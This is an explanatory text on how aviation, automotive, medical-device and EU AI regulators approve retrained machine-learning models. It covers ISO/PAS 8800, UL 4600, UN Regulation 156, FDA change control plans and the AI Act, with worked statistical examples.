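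A full reassessment also delays improvements. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week and makes a certain dangerous mistake once per million miles. During a six-month review of the retrained model, the old model would make that mistake about 52 times. The review is still worthwhile if it catches a new model that would have made more serious mistakes, but the delay reduces safety as well as costing money.

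The rules for cars and medical devices make the need for a new approval depend on what the change affects. Under the ordinary US medical-device rules, for example, a maker needs a new clearance if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. An engineer who has changed a few lines of code can often tell whether it could by reading the program. After retraining a model, the maker has to run tests to find out, so it matters a lot who chooses the tests and who sees the results.

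### Two newer standards for cars

ISO 26262 is of little help with these tests because it was designed for hand-written software. In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard but must later convert into one or withdraw.

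ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 (the standard for harm that occurs without a malfunction). Developers following it derive safety requirements for the learned component from those for the vehicle. They manage each dataset much as they would a part of the car, by specifying, collecting, checking and maintaining it. They also analyse what could cause the model to make errors, assess the software tools used for training, and argue that the resulting evidence is sufficient. After the car goes on sale, they have to monitor the model and reconsider that argument when conditions or the model change.

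If a detector misses wheelchair users, nothing has malfunctioned under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 instead classes the problem as a functional insufficiency. ISO/PAS 8800 helps developers identify likely causes, such as too few wheelchair users in the training data, and set a requirement for the next dataset. But it doesn't specify how many wheelchair users a detector may miss, so two companies could both follow it and choose different limits.

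UL 4600, drafted under Koopman's lead and first published by the US standards organisation UL in 2020, moves further from ISO 26262. It is meant for vehicles that drive without human supervision, and it requires a safety case instead of a fixed list of techniques. Developers may use any technique if they can show that it supports their claims. The standard also contains long lists of topics and known pitfalls that the safety case has to address. Someone independent of the developers then assesses the case.

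ISO 26262 recommends structural coverage. Under UL 4600, a developer could explain why coverage is uninformative for a neural network and offer detection rates for each kind of pedestrian instead. An assessor would have to decide whether those rates were adequate.

That freedom suits learned components, but a safety case can be wrong even if it is long and well organised. A Royal Air Force Nimrod had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. A list of techniques is easier to check, because the assessor can see whether the developer used each one.

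UL 4600 partly deals with this by having developers set safety performance indicators, measurements that can show a claim in the safety case to be false. Suppose the case claims that the car loses track of a nearby pedestrian for more than a second at most once per 100,000 encounters, but after retraining this happens three times in the first 50,000. If the claim were true, the chance of three or more such events would be about 1.4%, so the developers should investigate at once, even though nobody has been hurt.

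Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. An authority's power over a retrained car depends on the country where the car is sold.

### Approving software updates in advance

The European Union and Japan use type approval, in which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. They base many of these approvals on UN regulations under a 1958 agreement and usually recognise each other's approvals.

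Regulators granting type approval used to assume that a car would leave the factory more or less finished. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156*, which came into force on 22 January 2021, covers cars whose software changes later. It requires the manufacturer to have a software update management system, a set of procedures for planning, checking, recording and safely installing updates. An authority audits these procedures and issues a certificate for up to three years. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, the regulation covers both updates that a garage installs by cable and those sent over the air.

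The manufacturer must assess whether each update affects an existing approval. To help with this, an identifier called the RXSWIN represents the software relevant to one approval, such as the one for emergency braking. The manufacturer must always be able to show which software versions it covers.

If a carmaker retrains its pedestrian detector, the update is relevant to the car's approval under UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking in passenger cars and includes a test in which a dummy crosses the road. The carmaker has to determine whether the car still performs as approved and, if the change goes beyond what the authority approved, apply for an extension. Retraining the car's voice assistant probably doesn't affect any safety approval.

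This system makes it hard for a manufacturer to lose track of which model is in which car, but it is less effective at detecting new errors. The manufacturer is the first to assess its own update, and a car with a retrained detector could stop for the test dummy every time but fail to detect more wheelchair users than before.

In September 2026 the UN's experts were discussing amendments to add software identification to many more vehicle regulations, including Regulation 152, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*. A separate proposal on how to interpret Regulation 156, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, would require a software identifier for every approval that a manufacturer assesses when updating cars already on the road, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system.

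### The UN rules on automated driving

Regulation 156 covers how manufacturers manage updates, while a newer binding UN regulation, not yet in force, covers how well the car drives. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UN's vehicle forum had approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent the draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, to the countries in the 1958 agreement, which have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or chosen not to apply it yet.

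According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN rules apply to systems that can perform the whole driving task within a defined operational design domain, including those that may hand control back to a driver. The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does this with a safety case and a safety management system, supported by simulation, track tests and road tests. An authority reviews the case and audits whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report significant safety events.

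According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on pass/fail tests. This makes sense in an open domain, where no fixed set of tests is enough. But "competent and careful" does not specify a failure rate. If authorities interpret it differently, the same retrained model could satisfy one and not another, even though they are supposed to recognise each other's approvals. The experts have been writing a guidance document to reduce such differences.

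An organisation called Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road users" to which a car must respond. Some experts asked whether this would cover insects. The draft already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, so the group left the definition unchanged and agreed to discuss it later.

The forum also approved a global technical regulation with similar technical content under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. This regulation doesn't bind anyone directly. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), in which the US regulator, NHTSA, asked for public comments, each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text. A country that finds it can't do so notifies the forum and gives its reasons.

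### Self-certification and recall in the United States

American carmakers don't need a federal regulator's approval before they sell a car. Under a system that dates from a 1966 law, the manufacturer itself certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards. NHTSA can buy and test cars, investigate complaints and order a recall.

The federal standards cover features such as brakes, lights and airbags, and many assume a human driver. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 of them apply to unusual vehicle designs, particularly those with automated driving. Neither the standards nor this research sets a minimum for how well the software must drive, and as of May 2026 no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. Much of NHTSA's recent work has instead aimed to relieve manufacturers of rules. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026)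 describes these efforts, which include a request for comments on "vestigial" standards that may no longer serve safety.

A company can therefore retrain a model and install it in every car without asking NHTSA first. States can still impose their own conditions, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. If the company finds a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA within five working days and provide a free remedy. Waymo had installed the new software in all its cars before it filed the recall for the school-bus defect.

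The American concept of a defect fits learned components well. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels that broke in use, a federal appeals court ruled that a part can be defective because a significant number fail in normal operation, and that the government doesn't have to identify the engineering cause. NHTSA could therefore treat a detector's repeated failure to find wheelchair users as a defect without finding a faulty weight in the model.

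But someone has to notice the failures, which often means waiting for incidents. The ITF recommends that authorities require companies to report safety-relevant incidents, the distances their cars covered and the environments they drove in. It suggests that data on near misses may be useful too. Without the distances, a regulator can't tell whether an update made incidents rarer, the same difficulty as with Waymo's freeway incidents.

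### A change plan for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the maker makes them. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with the application for the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the changes in the plan without a new submission. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022, in what is now Section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, as IntuitionLabs' *FDA Predetermined Change Control Plan (PCCP) Guide* explains. The FDA issued *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* for devices with AI in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

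A plan has three parts: a description of the intended modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The table gives an example for hypothetical software that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung so that a radiologist looks at them sooner.

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Modifications | Retrain the network for new models of X-ray machine. The disease, the adult patients and the network's design stay the same |
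| Protocol: data | Test on 400 new X-rays with a collapsed lung and 1,000 without, all from hospitals that supplied no training images |
| Protocol: limits | Show with 95% confidence that the software finds at least 90% of collapsed lungs. On each type of machine, find at most 2 percentage points fewer than the authorised version |
| Protocol: update | Tell hospitals what has changed and keep the old version ready in case of trouble |
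| Impact assessment | Retraining may cause new errors on older machines, so test those separately |

Suppose the retrained network finds 376 of the 400 collapsed lungs, or 94%. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06 / 400) = 0.023,

so the true rate is probably at least 91.7%, and the network meets the overall limit. But 60 of the 400 X-rays came from an older type of machine. The authorised version found 57 of those and the retrained one finds 54, a drop from 95% to 90%. This breaks the 2-point limit, so the maker can't release the update under the plan. It can improve the network and test it again, or ask the FDA to approve the change separately.

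Only three X-rays caused this result. If the two versions are equally good and disagree on just those three, all three would go against the new version one time in eight. A better plan would require more X-rays from each type of machine and new test images after each failed attempt.

The plan compares each update with the authorised version. If it compared each update only with the previous one, ten updates could each lose 2 points, for a total loss of 20.

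According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), an authorised plan covers only the changes it specifies, and the guidance sets out when a modification still needs a new submission. Retraining the imaginary software to find pneumonia would give it a new medical purpose, so the maker would have to make a new submission to the FDA, however good the test results were.

### A device with a plan, and how rare such plans are

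Caption Guidance was an early example. The software tells people without specialist training how to move an ultrasound probe to take pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020. In an action plan for AI software published a year later, the agency noted that the maker had used a predetermined change control plan to incorporate future modifications.

The software's task suits such a plan because testers can measure the result directly. In a trial by Narang and colleagues (2021), eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used the software to scan 240 patients. Cardiologists judged the images good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in 98.8% of patients. After retraining the software, its maker can repeat this kind of measurement and compare the figures.

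*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on research by Dabek and colleagues, who found that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). For 72% of those plans, the public records mentioned all four elements that the researchers looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The confidential plans may contain elements that are missing from the public records.

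The researchers call the low figure a possible missed opportunity, but part of it has ordinary explanations. The FDA issued its final guidance late in the second of those three years, and many makers may have no changes that need a plan. In RAPS's *PCCPs*, the chief regulatory officer of the device maker Medtronic says that plans suit only changes that would otherwise require a new submission. An FDA official gives examples of changes in authorised plans, such as using a device with an additional compatible component or adding a genetic variant to a test. These are narrower than permission to keep retraining a network on whatever data come in, so 5.4% may well overstate the share of devices with advance approval for retraining.

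### Substantial modification under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes. The maker of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if it stays with its current user.

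Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a product counts as a new AI system if its intended purpose changes or if a change may affect its compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. But if a system continues to learn in service, the resulting changes don't count as substantial if the maker determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

That exception describes a system that adapts automatically, whereas most medical products use frozen models that the maker retrains and replaces. The Act's general definition suits these products better, because a change can be a substantial modification only if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it. A maker could therefore include scheduled retraining in the first assessment, much as it would for the FDA. The Act is less clear about unplanned retraining that corrects a weakness without changing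 the purpose or design. It requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*.

These rules don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. High-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as some biometric systems, have until 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to 27 July. Lawmakers postponed the requirements mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

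Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars. For products such as cars, aircraft and now machinery, the EU will put corresponding requirements into each sector's own laws. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles.

The amended Act also gives makers a reason not to improve their products. If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a medical device before August 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 anyway.) Whether new weights in the same network count as a significant design change is debatable, so a cautious maker might leave a known weakness in place rather than risk having to meet the new requirements.

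### Who bears the risk of a change

Authorities thus have three main ways to deal with change, and each requires different evidence before a new model reaches the public.

| | Freeze and reassess | Approve the update process | Correct after incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | Aircraft | FDA change plans | Cars in the United States |
| Evidence before release | An assessment of the new version that the authority accepts | Results within limits that the authority agreed in advance | Whatever the maker considers sufficient |
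| Who judges the results | The authority | The maker, by the agreed rules | The maker, and later the regulator |
| Main danger | A known weakness stays in service | The agreed tests miss a new error | People get hurt before anyone finds the error |

The UN rules for cars combine elements of all three. An authority reviews the safety case before sale, Regulation 156 covers the update process, and the manufacturer must report safety events afterwards.

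The maker's financial risk also varies. With reassessment, the maker pays for the review and loses sales while waiting. With recalls, it can release an update immediately but has to pay for the remedy if the update proves defective. In every case, other people bear the physical risk. Patients may be able to ask how a doctor reached a diagnosis, but a pedestrian has no say in which software version an approaching car is running.

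Approving the process works best when the maker can measure the relevant harm before release. The imaginary X-ray software has one narrow task, experts can establish the right answers, and a radiologist still looks at every image. Testing it on a few thousand X-rays can reveal a harmful change in its error rate. For a driverless car, the worst errors are much rarer and may occur in situations that nobody has listed. Under the zero-failure formula, it takes about three million encounters without a certain mistake to show that an update causes that mistake in fewer than one in a million encounters. There is also nobody to check the detector's output before it affects whether the car brakes.

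A carmaker could still use a change plan for a narrow set of changes. An authority might agree to let it retrain the detector on images of new kinds of road sign, provided that pedestrian detection doesn't get worse by more than a stated amount in any listed condition. Extending the service to a new city would need a separate review, because the plan's tests would come from streets where the car already drives.
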